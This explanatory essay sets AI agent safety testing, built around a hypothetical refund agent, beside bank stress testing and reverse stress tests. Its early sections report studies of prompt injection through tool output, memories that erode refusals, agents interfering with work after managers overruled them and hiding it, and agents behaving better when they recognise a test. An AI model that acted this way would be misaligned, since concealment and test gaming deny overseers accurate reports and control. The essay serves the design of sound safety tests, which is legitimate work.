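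Mou and colleagues also held the style of attack fixed and varied when the agent met the hostile text, where in the tool's output it appeared, and how the output was formatted. All three affected the risk. Plain text was riskier than structured formats such as JSON, so the shop could reduce the risk by changing the output format, without changing the model.

### What the agent remembers

Some agents keep records of earlier jobs and consult them on new ones. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through a set of ordinary software problems and save the strategies it had learned. Before that, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, although nobody had retrained or attacked the model.

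In another experiment, similar to the refund desk example, the same team wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a certain kind of action had earned good feedback. It then gave seven models a new case where that action would be wrong. The models took it in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, and never did so without the history. A note in the prompt saying that memories were only for reference lowered the rate to 51.4 per cent.

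In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent dealt with 100 rounds of customers, and the team tested it every ten rounds. It stayed stable until round 60 and then abruptly got worse. According to the logs, shortly before the decline it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was a single run with ten test questions at each point, so the timing is unreliable, but testing the agent only at launch would have missed the decline.

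Comparing an agent with and without memory isolates the effect of memory but doesn't explain what causes it. The saved material also makes the prompt longer, and length alone might weaken a model's refusals. A better control would be a history of the same length with no relevant lessons in it. The shop's own list of conditions, by contrast, varies how much history the agent has, from none to several conversations, but not what that history rewarded.

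### Do contrived dilemmas force a bad choice?

Critics of these experiments object that the designer leaves the agent only one way out, so it is no surprise when the agent takes it. PropensityBench is the most open to this objection because its safe tool never works. The agent may give up, but that only brings on the next, stronger message, and only the forbidden act ends the run early. Sehwag and colleagues do use a program to check that the agent can gather everything it needs to call the safe tool, but this does little to answer the objection when every call fails.

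The objection doesn't excuse the agents, because they could have declined at any point, and o3 avoided acting unsafely in nearly nine scenarios out of ten. But it is a reason not to treat the 46.9 per cent figure as a guide to how agents behave when the safe route works.

Some designers have built in a safe option. Each dilemma by Wang and colleagues offers the agent six actions. Three are permitted, and one of those ends the task. The agent can choose freely, but the dilemmas are hardly typical, because the team had a model rewrite each story until the conflict was sharp enough.

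Lynch and colleagues tested this objection by repeating the labelling experiment with a third permitted answer, declining to label. Wrong labels fell from 74.4 to 16.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, from 82.2 to 26.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. So the critics are largely right about the original version, where most of the wrong labels depended on the models having no option to decline. But some models still gave false labels when they could decline, and almost stopped when the consequence was reversed.

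The refund agent's safe option is to leave the claim open and call a member of staff. The tester should try this option, by hand or with a script, and not just mention it in the instructions. The test should confirm that the simulated staff member answers and that the grader passes the run. If nobody answers, a wrongful payment is much weaker evidence that the agent is unsafe, because the agent couldn't complete the safe option.

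### What to put in the suite, and how to grade it

A safety suite for the refund agent could take a claim that the current policy forbids and vary one thing at a time, with a control that matches everything else:

| Condition | Changed version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Goal against rule | a target to settle every claim today | the same claim with no target |
| Time pressure | five messages pressing for speed | five neutral messages |
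| Threat to the agent | a note that complaints will lead to its replacement | a note about an unrelated software change |
| Hostile text | an order note containing an instruction to pay | an order note of the same length without one |
| Memory | past cases where refunds earned high ratings | past cases where ratings had nothing to do with refunds |
| Weak safeguard | the payment tool times out | the payment tool rejects the claim |
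| Tool name | a bland name for the manual form | a name that signals the bypass |

The suite should also vary the stakes and include small refunds, because the agents Wang's team tested were more careless when little was at risk. Changing one setting at a time won't expose the agent's weakness, which requires three conditions together, but it will show which settings make the agent less safe, and testers should combine those first.

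Unsafe acts differ in kind, so what an agent does matters as well as how often it fails. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, managers at an AI company overrule an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13. Opus told the team every time it interfered, which gave people a chance to reverse the interference. Gemini hid what it had done in 11 runs and presented the work as normal.

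The low, medium and high grades that Rabanser and colleagues use don't separate open acts from hidden ones. A scale for the refund agent might do so like this, grading each run by the worst thing in it:

| Grade | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| No failure | declined, waited or called staff |
| Warning sign | tried to pay, but the payment tool blocked it |
| Open failure | paid a forbidden refund and reported it accurately |
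| Unreported failure | paid and left it out of its report |
| Concealed failure | paid and recorded something false |

The amount lost and whether the shop can get it back should go in separate columns from the grade. If they counted toward it, a hidden $20 payment could get the same grade as an open $900 one.

The grade has to cover the whole run. The headline rate from Wang and colleagues counts only the act that ends a run, so it misses an agent that takes a harmful step halfway and then stops. Jia and colleagues use two measures, a program that flags forbidden tool calls and a judge that reads the full transcript. The two agreed on roughly 81 to 85 per cent of runs, so the score for the rest depends on which measure is used. For the shop, a program can compare the agent's report with the payment log, and a person can read the runs where the two differ.

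Whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule is a separate question. The refund agent's hidden weakness involves no apparent bad intent. The agent pays refunds under an outdated policy that it believes is current. The shop can fix this by giving it the current policy and adding a date check to the manual form. If the agent had read the 30-day limit and paid anyway, the shop would lose the same money, but a new document wouldn't help, and the shop would have to remove the agent's access to the form.

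## What did bank supervisors' fixed scenarios miss?

Bank supervisors relied on fixed scenarios long before anyone tested AI agents with them, and some of their tests failed in ways that economists have since studied in detail. Like a fixed test suite for agents, a supervisory stress test uses conditions written in advance, putting every bank through the same imagined recession. A tester can run an agent and watch what it does, but supervisors have to calculate how a bank would fare because they cannot put it through a real recession.

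### From a scenario to a capital requirement

US officials first stress tested the big banks in 2009, as an emergency measure to restore confidence, as Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank (the Fed for short), now runs a test every year. It works roughly like this:

1. The Fed writes a scenario, which gives the path of unemployment, property prices, share prices and interest rates over a little more than two years. In the severe scenario, unemployment rises to at least 10 per cent.
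2. The Fed's models estimate what each bank would lose and earn along that path.
3. From those estimates the Fed projects each bank's capital ratio, which is roughly shareholders' equity divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.
4. The largest projected fall in the ratio determines how much extra capital the bank must hold.

That extra amount is the *stress capital buffer*. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

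buffer = max(largest fall in the ratio + four quarters of dividends, 2.5%).

Suppose a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12 to 9 per cent in the Fed's scenario, and its dividends come to 0.4 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the sum of the 3-point fall and the dividends, 3.4 per cent, on top of a fixed minimum of 4.5 per cent. If the Fed chose a milder scenario and the ratio fell by only 1.6 points, the sum would be 2.0 per cent, so the buffer would be set at its floor of 2.5 per cent.

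A weak bank can look strong because the scenario or the models are wrong, or because the calculation leaves out some of what the bank will own. The US test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had all three problems.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee American home loans. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of these loans. A 1992 law created a supervisor for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base a capital standard on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test. When it came into force in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company able to meet the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

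In each of the 24 quarters the test was in force, both companies reported more capital than it required. Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had only just met the test in 2003. In September 2008 the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. The US Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen worked out what had gone wrong by rebuilding the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business and caused most of their losses. OFHEO had used mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how likely such loans were to default. It never re-estimated the model, although lending practices later changed a great deal.

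To separate the model's errors from the scenario's, Frame and colleagues gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. Even with this perfect scenario, its forecast of the two-year default rate stayed near 0.5 per cent. The actual rate was about 2.0 per cent at the end of 2007 and about 2.5 per cent in 2008, four to five times the forecast.

Re-estimating the same model every quarter on recent loans would have roughly halved the errors after 2006, because the relationships it estimated had changed. For example, in the data from before 2000, a borrower with a deposit of less than 10 per cent was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down 40 per cent or more. In the data from 2001 to 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely.

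Frame and colleagues then ran the full ten-year test with three versions of the model and two paths for house prices. The table shows when estimated losses would first have exceeded the capital that the law required regardless of the test, which was 0.45 per cent of loan guarantees.

| Loan model | OFHEO's house price path | Actual path after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | third quarter of 2008 | fourth quarter of 2007 |
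| Re-estimated every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 | almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | near the end of 2007 | by the third quarter of 2006 |

The top left cell is the test as OFHEO ran it, which would have given its warning in the quarter when the companies failed. Updating the model with data that supervisors could have had at the time would have brought the warning forward by three quarters. The right-hand column depends on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew the path prices would take. The extra variables, mainly local unemployment and county house prices, affected the size of the warning more than its date. By the time of the rescue, on OFHEO's own price path, they raised the estimated loss from 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the loans. The original model's estimate was 0.51 per cent.

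OFHEO's scenario was milder than the real crisis. It used the path of house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, which included a fall of 11 per cent from peak to trough. In the crisis, prices fell by almost 18 per cent nationally. This difference helps to explain why the companies failed despite the test, but it doesn't by itself show that the test was badly designed. Frame and colleagues reject the argument that the scenario was simply too soft. A supervisor could always choose a scenario so extreme that no company meeting the standard would ever fail, but the cost in lending might exceed the benefit. The 18 per cent fall was also unprecedented in the national price records.

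In OFHEO's scenario, house prices rose by about 2 per cent over the first ten quarters before they started to fall. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so many of the newer loans got through their riskiest period before the stress began. Two scenarios with the same 11 per cent fall in house prices could have produced quite different losses depending on when the fall came.

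Even the improved test suggests that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all, which Frame and colleagues don't believe. They blame OFHEO's "no new business" assumption, under which the test covered only the loans already on the books, as though the companies would stop buying mortgages on the day of the test. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. OFHEO deliberately left out future loans. Including them would have required guessing their number and risk, and the congressional auditors advised against it in 2002.

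OFHEO never updated the model, and Frame and colleagues suggest that publication may have been one reason. The law required OFHEO to disclose the whole test, and it printed every scenario, equation and coefficient in the government's official journal, so any material change would have required a cumbersome procedure. Publication also allowed outsiders to rebuild the test and find the fault, but years too late to help.

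### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to technology companies and had more than $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Frightened depositors withdrew their money faster than the bank could raise cash.

The Fed had published its severe scenario for 2022 thirteen months earlier. It combined a deep global recession with a collapse in commercial property and share prices. Interest rates in the scenario fell and stayed very low, as the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) notes. All the banks in the 2022 test passed. Tully's *The Fed's 'stress tests' were supposed to save banks* (2023) compared the scenario with events. For the first quarter of 2023, the scenario had three-month Treasury bills paying 0.1 per cent and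 inflation at 1.4 per cent, but the bills actually paid 4.4 per cent and inflation was 6 per cent.

OFHEO tested the right kind of shock but made it too small, using an 11 per cent fall in house prices rather than 18 per cent. The Fed's 2022 scenario moved interest rates in the wrong direction. Bonds gain value when rates fall, so a more severe scenario with a steeper fall in rates would have made Silicon Valley Bank's bonds look safer. OFHEO's test, by contrast, ran interest rates both up and down. The Fed had cut the number of its scenarios after a 2018 law relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks.

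In any case, the Fed had never tested Silicon Valley Bank. Under the relaxed rules, a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets took the test only in even years. It also had to average more than $100 billion over four quarters to qualify, and then had two to three years of practice runs, according to Tully. Silicon Valley Bank, which had grown faster than the timetable allowed for, crossed the threshold at the end of 2021 and failed before its first test.

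Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision as a Fed governor after the 2008 crisis, and Steven Kelly, a researcher on financial crises at Yale, have both doubted that stress testing Silicon Valley Bank would have helped. There are good grounds for doubt. In the 2022 scenario, interest rates moved in the bank's favour. Like many banks of its size, it had also chosen to leave unrealised gains and losses on its available-for-sale bonds out of its regulatory capital, so even a scenario with rising rates might have shown only part of the damage. And the immediate cause of the bank's failure was a run by depositors, which a capital test doesn't measure.

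The practice runs before a first test might have helped, because they would have brought Fed staff into closer contact with the bank's risk managers, and someone might have asked about the bonds. But that benefit would have come more from close supervision than from the scenario. In 2022 the Fed already listed interest rate risk among its priorities for supervising banks of this size, and the bank still failed.

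According to the Levy Economics Institute, the scenario that sets capital requirements in 2026 still has interest rates falling in a recession, because the Fed assumes that it would cut them. The scenario therefore leaves out a recession in which inflation keeps rates high. In the 2026 test, banks' capital ratios were projected to fall by only 1.6 points, whereas two years earlier the figure had been 2.8. The institute attributes this to higher projected income, much of it from high interest rates, rather than to lower losses. The test counts the income from high rates but only part of the damage they do to the value of bonds. If that is right, the direction of the interest-rate shock is still a weakness of the test three years after the problem became obvious.

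### The dispute over publishing the test

For years the Fed kept many details of its stress test models private. In December 2024 it said it would make the test more open, and banking groups sued it the same month to get more of a say. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios, and the 2026 scenarios themselves.

The case for disclosure rests largely on fairness. A bank's requirement could change sharply from one year to the next because of a model the bank couldn't examine, and it had no effective way to appeal. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by one of the groups that sued, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, made this argument when the Board voted and regretted that it had taken a lawsuit to get to that point. The banks also said outside comment would make the models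 more accurate. The OFHEO case gives that some support, since outsiders found the errors.

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, cast the only vote against. His Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, lists ten objections. The most important for anyone who designs tests are these:

- **Gaming.** Banks can move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate. They can also make themselves look safer for the test, for example with temporary hedges that they could not keep up in a real crisis.
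- **Stagnation.** If every material change needs a public consultation, the models will fall behind as banks invent new products.
- **A one-way ratchet.** Banks will object when a model overstates their risk and keep quiet when it understates it, so each round of comment will tend to weaken the test.
- **Copying.** Banks may neglect their own risk models and manage to the Fed's. They would then share its blind spots and crowd into the same assets.

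Barr also pointed out that the Fed could start with secrecy and publish later, but could not undo publication. He said the proposal's new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed said that changes to its model of bank revenue largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would use the industry's own estimates, which banks would then have a reason to make more optimistic.

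In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep every bank's buffer at its existing level until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that took account of public comment. Barr dissented again, saying in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that the stagnation he had predicted "is occurring today". He was only partly right, because the freeze left banks with requirements based on outdated results, but it was a one-off delay while a new procedure started, not a case of models falling behind year after year. In the same statement Barr complained that the Fed had changed several models in ways that made the test less severe, which fits his ratchet better than stagnation.

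All 32 banks passed the test in June 2026 (ABC News, *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks*, 2026), and their total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020 (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). This could mean that the banks were stronger, that high rates had inflated their income, or that the models had become more lenient. The published totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Running the old models on the 2026 balance sheets would help considerably, much as Frame and colleagues ran several versions of OFHEO's model on the same loans.

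The Fed's Board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to invite comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account. The averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on. Banks with large trading books will face two sets of market shocks instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr was again the lone dissenter. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, went further, saying supervisors should stop using the test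 to set capital and use it to look for weaknesses instead.

A second market shock is a small improvement, because a bank can no longer prepare for just one pattern of losses. Averaging two years' results makes a bank's requirement slower to rise when the latest test finds more risk. If the projected fall in its ratio rose from 1.6 points one year to 2.8 the next, the requirement would be based on 2.2. When projected falls are shrinking, averaging keeps the requirement higher than the latest test alone would.

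Economic theory doesn't fully support either side. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner ask how much a supervisor should reveal about the results. In a simple example of their reasoning, with invented numbers, every bank must raise 100 by selling an asset. The asset is worth 120 at half the banks and 90 at the other half, and only the supervisor knows which banks are which. If the supervisor reveals nothing, buyers pay the average, 105, and every bank survives. Publishing the results would cause the weaker half to fail. In worse times, when the assets are worth 110 and 70, the average is 90, and every bank would fail if the supervisor revealed nothing. The supervisor should then reveal just enough to let buyers identify a group of banks whose assets average 100, made up of all the strong banks and a third of the weak ones.

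This theory is about publishing results, but the Fed's dispute is about publishing models. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Leitner and Basil Williams agree that keeping models secret discourages gaming, but find that it can also discourage useful lending, because a bank that can't predict the test may avoid good investments for fear of failing. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much the supervisor knows about the bank. So Barr may well be right about gaming, but that doesn't mean the Fed should keep everything secret.

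### Which of these blind spots do agent tests share?

Tests of AI agents can also apply a shock in the wrong direction. Suppose the shop tests its refund agent with an outdated policy that allows refunds for 14 days, when the current limit is 30. The agent will refuse refunds that customers are owed, but the old policy gives it no reason to pay a forbidden one. Shortening the limit to 7 days makes the test harsher but still can't reveal that safety failure, while an outdated policy that allows 60 days can. Testers can also misjudge which direction is dangerous. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied, for example, broke more rules when the stakes were low. This blind spot is easier to remove for agents than for banks, because a tester can run every change in both directions.

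The problem of stale models applies only partly to the shop. The shop tests its real agent, so it doesn't need a statistical model of how the agent behaves. But it does need a simulated customer, a stand-in for the payment tool and a judge, any of which can go out of date. If the stand-in always answers within a second and the real tool has begun to time out at busy hours, the suite will keep giving good results even though it no longer matches the shop's real conditions. OFHEO could have caught its error by comparing forecast defaults with actual ones every quarter. The shop can similarly use its logs to check whether time-outs, complaints and blocked payments are as common in the test as in real trading.

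The banks that stress tests excluded resemble agents that go into use without a safety test of their own, as most of the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed appear to have done. When tests happen matters as much as which banks or agents they cover. Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its category between tests, and an agent can do that in an afternoon. If the shop raises the agent's payment limit from $50 to any amount, or its supplier replaces the underlying model, the last test was of a different system. Requiring a new test after any such change would close most of the gap, while annual testing would leave it open.

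For an agent, new business is everything it takes on after the test. This includes new work, such as handling exchanges as well as refunds, and new memories, like the high rating that led the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation to misbehave. A test at launch resembles OFHEO's test of the loans already on the books, because the agent doesn't yet have the experience that will do the damage. The shop can simulate a few months of customers before it runs the suite, but it has to guess what they will be like, which was also OFHEO's problem. It can easily try several guesses, though, including a run of customers who reward the agent for breaking the rules.

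Adaptation to a known test probably affects agents more than banks. A bank has to rearrange its balance sheet to suit a published model, which costs money. A developer can tune an agent against a public benchmark without meaning any harm, and the benchmark's tasks may end up in the next model's training data. GPT-5's much stronger resistance to a familiar style of attack in the tests by Mou and colleagues seems to fit this pattern, though it doesn't prove that training on that style was the reason. An agent may also recognise a test while it is running and behave better because of it, which is a form of window dressing. The shop can check for adaptation by writing new, equally hard versions of its test cases, keeping them unpublished, and comparing the agent's failure rate on the two sets. It is harder to decide how much of a suite to keep secret because, as with OFHEO's test, outsiders can't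 find mistakes in what they can't see.

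## How does a reverse stress test work, and what did banks learn from it?

Supervisors who write a scenario have to choose the direction of the shock as well as its size. In 2022 the Fed chose falling interest rates, shortly before rates rose. A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure, so no one has to choose the direction in advance.

### The UK rule

In December 2009 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, told firms to find the scenarios most likely to make their business models unviable. They had 12 months to add the exercise to their existing stress tests, Langton reported in *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement* (2009). The rule covered banks, building societies, most insurers and the larger investment firms. Its text appears in *Reverse stress testing*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the FSA's successors.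 It requires a firm to test its business plan "to failure". The firm must identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan fail, assess how likely they are, and act if the risk is higher than it is willing to accept.

Under the rule, a firm fails when the market loses confidence in it and it can no longer do business, for example because other firms refuse to trade with it or shareholders refuse to put in more capital. This can happen "well before" the firm exhausts its financial resources.

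Paul Sharma, the FSA's director of prudential policy, called the reverse stress test a "separate, but complementary exercise", according to MPA's *FSA strengthens stress testing*. An ordinary stress test helps a firm decide how much capital to hold. The reverse test identifies hardships the firm could not survive, which helps it see which parts of the business to change. The FSA said it would not use the results directly to set capital requirements, so firms had less reason to hide what they found.

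The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) explains how to run a reverse stress test. A firm starts with a wide set of plausible scenarios, which it can build from a cause (too much lending to a risky sector), a consequence (nobody will trade with the firm) or an impact (income dries up). It keeps only those in which it would fail even after its managers had done everything currently open to them. These can include excessive caution, if that would lose the firm so much business that it failed. The firm then eliminates the less likely scenarios, which it can do by ranking them without estimating any probabilities. Those that remain are the most likely given that the firm fails, but all of them may still be very unlikely.

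### Finding the most likely failure

A bank can calculate the answer if it has a model of its losses. *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) starts with the simplest case. Let r be a list of changes in risk factors, such as house prices and unemployment, measured from their expected values. Let w list the loss caused by one unit of change in each factor, so that the total loss is w·r. The changes follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. The task is to find the most likely scenario with a loss of ℓ or more.

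Under a normal distribution, a scenario becomes less likely as its distance from the expected outcome grows, with distance defined as

d(r) = √(rᵀΣ⁻¹r).

Statisticians call this the *Mahalanobis distance*. It measures a combined move in standard deviations and allows for correlation, so two factors that usually rise together cover less distance when they do so than when they move apart. The task is now to minimise d(r) subject to w·r ≥ ℓ. At the minimum, Σ⁻¹r must point in the same direction as w, so r is some multiple of Σw. Choosing the multiple that makes the loss exactly ℓ gives

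r* = ℓΣw / (wᵀΣw).

Each entry of Σw is the covariance of one factor with the total loss. In the most likely failure, each factor therefore moves in proportion to that covariance, not to how much loss it causes.

For example, suppose a bank is exposed to two factors, a fall in house prices and a rise in unemployment. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The bank loses 2 for each unit of the first and 1 for each unit of the second, so w = (2, 1). It fails if it loses 3. Then Σw = (2.5, 2) and wᵀΣw = 7, so r* = 3 × (2.5, 2) / 7, or about (1.07, 0.86). The table compares r* with other ways to lose exactly 3.

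| Fall in house prices | Rise in unemployment | Distance | Likelihood relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.73 | 42% |
| 0 | 3 | 3.46 | 0.5% |

Unemployment does half as much damage per unit as house prices, but it moves almost as far because the two tend to get worse together. If the correlation were −0.8, the answer would be (2, −1), and unemployment would improve in the most likely failure. Glasserman and his co-authors found a real case of a factor improving in this way, in a basket of currencies that was half pounds. In the most likely large loss, the yen rose by about 1 per cent against the dollar. That rise earned the portfolio money, so a tester who made every factor worse would never have included it. It was part of the most likely loss because the yen had tended to rise in the pound's worst months.

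*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) reverses the problem. It sets a maximum distance to limit how implausible a scenario may be, then searches for the largest loss within that distance. When losses are linear, the resulting scenario lies in the same direction as r*.

They also show that a scenario is most plausible when the factors a tester doesn't want to stress are set to their expected values, given the stressed ones. Suppose the bank above tests a 1.5-unit fall in house prices. If it holds unemployment still, it loses 3 in a scenario at a distance of 1.73. If it lets unemployment rise by the expected 0.75, it loses 3.75 at a distance of 1.5, so the scenario is both more severe and more plausible.

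An agent tester faces a similar choice. Changing one setting at a time is the right way to find out what causes a failure, but the test can be unrealistic because problems can occur together. When the shop's payment tool times out, for example, customers probably become impatient too. Suppose the refund agent has an outdated policy in 2 per cent of conversations, the tool times out in 1 per cent, and customers press for speed in 10 per cent. If the three are independent, they coincide in 2 of every 100,000 conversations. If 60 per cent of customers press for speed when the tool has timed out, they coincide in 12. The shop can use its logs to count how often all three happen together.

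The most likely failure is always one that barely counts as a failure. Any loss greater than ℓ lies further out and is less likely, so r* sits on the boundary, where the loss is exactly ℓ, and doesn't show how large losses could get. Similarly, if small claims are the most common, a search for the refund agent's most likely wrongful payment will tend to return a small one. A shop that worries about large losses should define the failure as, say, a forbidden payment of more than $500.

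### When losses aren't linear

Real loans don't lose money in proportion to a shock. Breuer and his co-authors modelled 100 loans in Swiss francs, worth €1 million in total, to customers whose home currency was the euro. The bank expected to make about €16,000 on them. For the riskier class of borrower, a hand-picked scenario in which GDP shrank by 3 per cent, a move of 5.42 standard deviations, lowered the expected profit by about €50. The worst scenario at the same distance turned it into a loss of €98,101. The drop from expected profit to loss was about 11 per cent of the portfolio's value, more than the 8 per cent that the bank had to hold as capital against it. The danger to these loans came from the exchange rate, and the hand-picked scenario, though harsh, had almost nothing to do with it.

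The most harmful direction can also reverse as shocks get larger. For the safer borrowers, the worst case within four standard deviations was a weaker franc, which cut the euro value of the bank's margin and lowered its expected profit to €13,859. Within six standard deviations, the worst case was a much stronger franc, which raised what customers owed until many of them defaulted, and the bank lost €135,203. A tester who found the worst direction with small shocks and then tried larger shocks only in that direction would have missed this loss.

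Factors can also do more damage together than separately. In the riskier franc portfolio, the worst-case moves within four standard deviations accounted for only 66 per cent of the worst-case loss when applied one at a time. The rest came from their combination. The equivalent figure for the refund agent's hidden weakness is zero, because none of its three settings does any harm alone.

When losses bend like this, several quite different routes to failure may be about equally likely. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) therefore recommends reporting a set of scenarios. The set contains every failing scenario whose likelihood is at least e^(−ε/2) times that of the most likely one, where the tester chooses ε. With ε = 1, the cut-off is 61 per cent, so only the first two rows of the table above would stay. Those rows describe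 nearly the same scenario, but with curved losses the set might include both a trade war and an energy shortage. A bank that reported only the most likely scenario might prepare for one and overlook the other, although the difference in likelihood could be smaller than the error in the estimates.

### When the distribution is unknown

The formula also assumes that the bank knows how its risk factors behave, which it is least likely to know for extreme moves. Under a normal distribution, a weekly loss of five standard deviations or more happens about once in 3.5 million weeks. Glasserman and colleagues found that weekly returns on world share indices fit a *t distribution* with five degrees of freedom much better. This distribution has the same bell shape but heavier tails, so a loss that large happens about once in 1,500 weeks. With the same covariances and linear losses, the most likely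 scenario is the same under both distributions. But a bank that assumed a normal distribution would treat as practically impossible a loss that it should expect about every 30 years.

Their own method assumes less. It averages the factor moves from past periods in which the portfolio lost at least ℓ, then scales the average down because, with heavy tails, the average large loss is more extreme than the most likely one. For typical market data, the multiplier is between 0.80 and 0.86.

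This works well if there are enough past disasters to average. In simulations with five risk factors and 500 extreme observations, the method's 95 per cent confidence regions contained the true answer about 95 per cent of the time. That fell to 84 to 89 per cent with 50 observations, and to 25 to 31 per cent with ten. Few banks have even ten comparable crises in their records. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) later extended the method to deal with this shortage of data. If losses of the chosen size have never happened, the basic method has no data to average.

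The shop's logs have the same problem. They may contain thousands of time-outs and thousands of hurried customers but no conversation that combines a time-out, a hurried customer and an outdated policy. The shop can still use the logs to rank conditions roughly, which is all the FSA asked of banks.

### The European exercise of 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, ran its first reverse stress test on geopolitical risk in 2026 and published the results on 31 July. The ECB set the outcome, a fall of at least 300 basis points (3 percentage points) in each bank's capital ratio, and each of the 110 participating banks wrote its own scenario for reaching it. About a fifth chose a larger fall. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains the target by comparing it with past crises. In the EU banking sectors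 that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, the median fall was 225 to 250 basis points. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would rescue them.

Even a simple target is easy to get wrong. Hurlin and his co-authors, writing before the exercise, coded a fall of three percentage points as a fall to 97 per cent of the starting ratio. A bank that began at 15 per cent would then fail at 14.55 per cent instead of 12, so a far milder shock would count as a failure. To catch such errors, agent testers should run their failure check on a few known cases before they start searching.

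The ECB asked banks for the scenario most relevant to them, whereas the UK rule and the mathematics above look for the most likely one. Banks could combine up to five triggers, and they wrote about wars, sanctions, broken supply chains, energy shortages, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the US, or tension over Taiwan. Some scenarios were recessions, and others combined stagnation with inflation. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others. Bad loans caused most of the damage in some scenarios, and lower income from interest did in others. A single supervisory scenario could have covered only one of these combinations.

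Some banks also needed much larger shocks than others to lose the same 300 basis points. The ECB points out that a bank that needs an implausibly severe scenario might carry little risk, or might have a model that responds too weakly. A few models oddly showed loan losses falling under stress. Some banks' simulations had no clear connection to the lending most exposed to geopolitical trouble.

The ECB also found that many banks' stress tests did not capture well how capital losses and cash shortages affect each other. The *liquidity coverage ratio* compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it could expect to lose in a month of stress, and must normally be at least 100 per cent. In the banks' own scenarios, the median ratio fell only from 186 to 163 per cent. Many banks modelled the effect on their cash reasonably well, but several projected no meaningful strain even after losing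 a large part of their capital. Depositors and lenders tend to leave a bank in that position, and the UK rule had defined failure as the point where confidence in the bank is lost.

The banks' remedies often looked sensible for each bank on its own. Of the participants, 59 per cent would suspend or cut dividends, 50 per cent would reduce or stop new business, 40 per cent would sell loans or other assets, and 22 per cent would raise new capital. In a crisis that hit them all, many would be selling at once to few buyers, and they would not get the prices they had assumed. The ECB called some of the plans overly optimistic for this reason. It could see the problem only by comparing all 110 answers, because each bank had taken the rest of the market as given.

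According to the ECB's press release (2026), supervisors will use the results in discussions with banks and to assess how well banks manage risk. The results won't change the ECB's guidance on how much extra capital each bank should hold, although poor risk management could still affect a bank's binding capital requirement.

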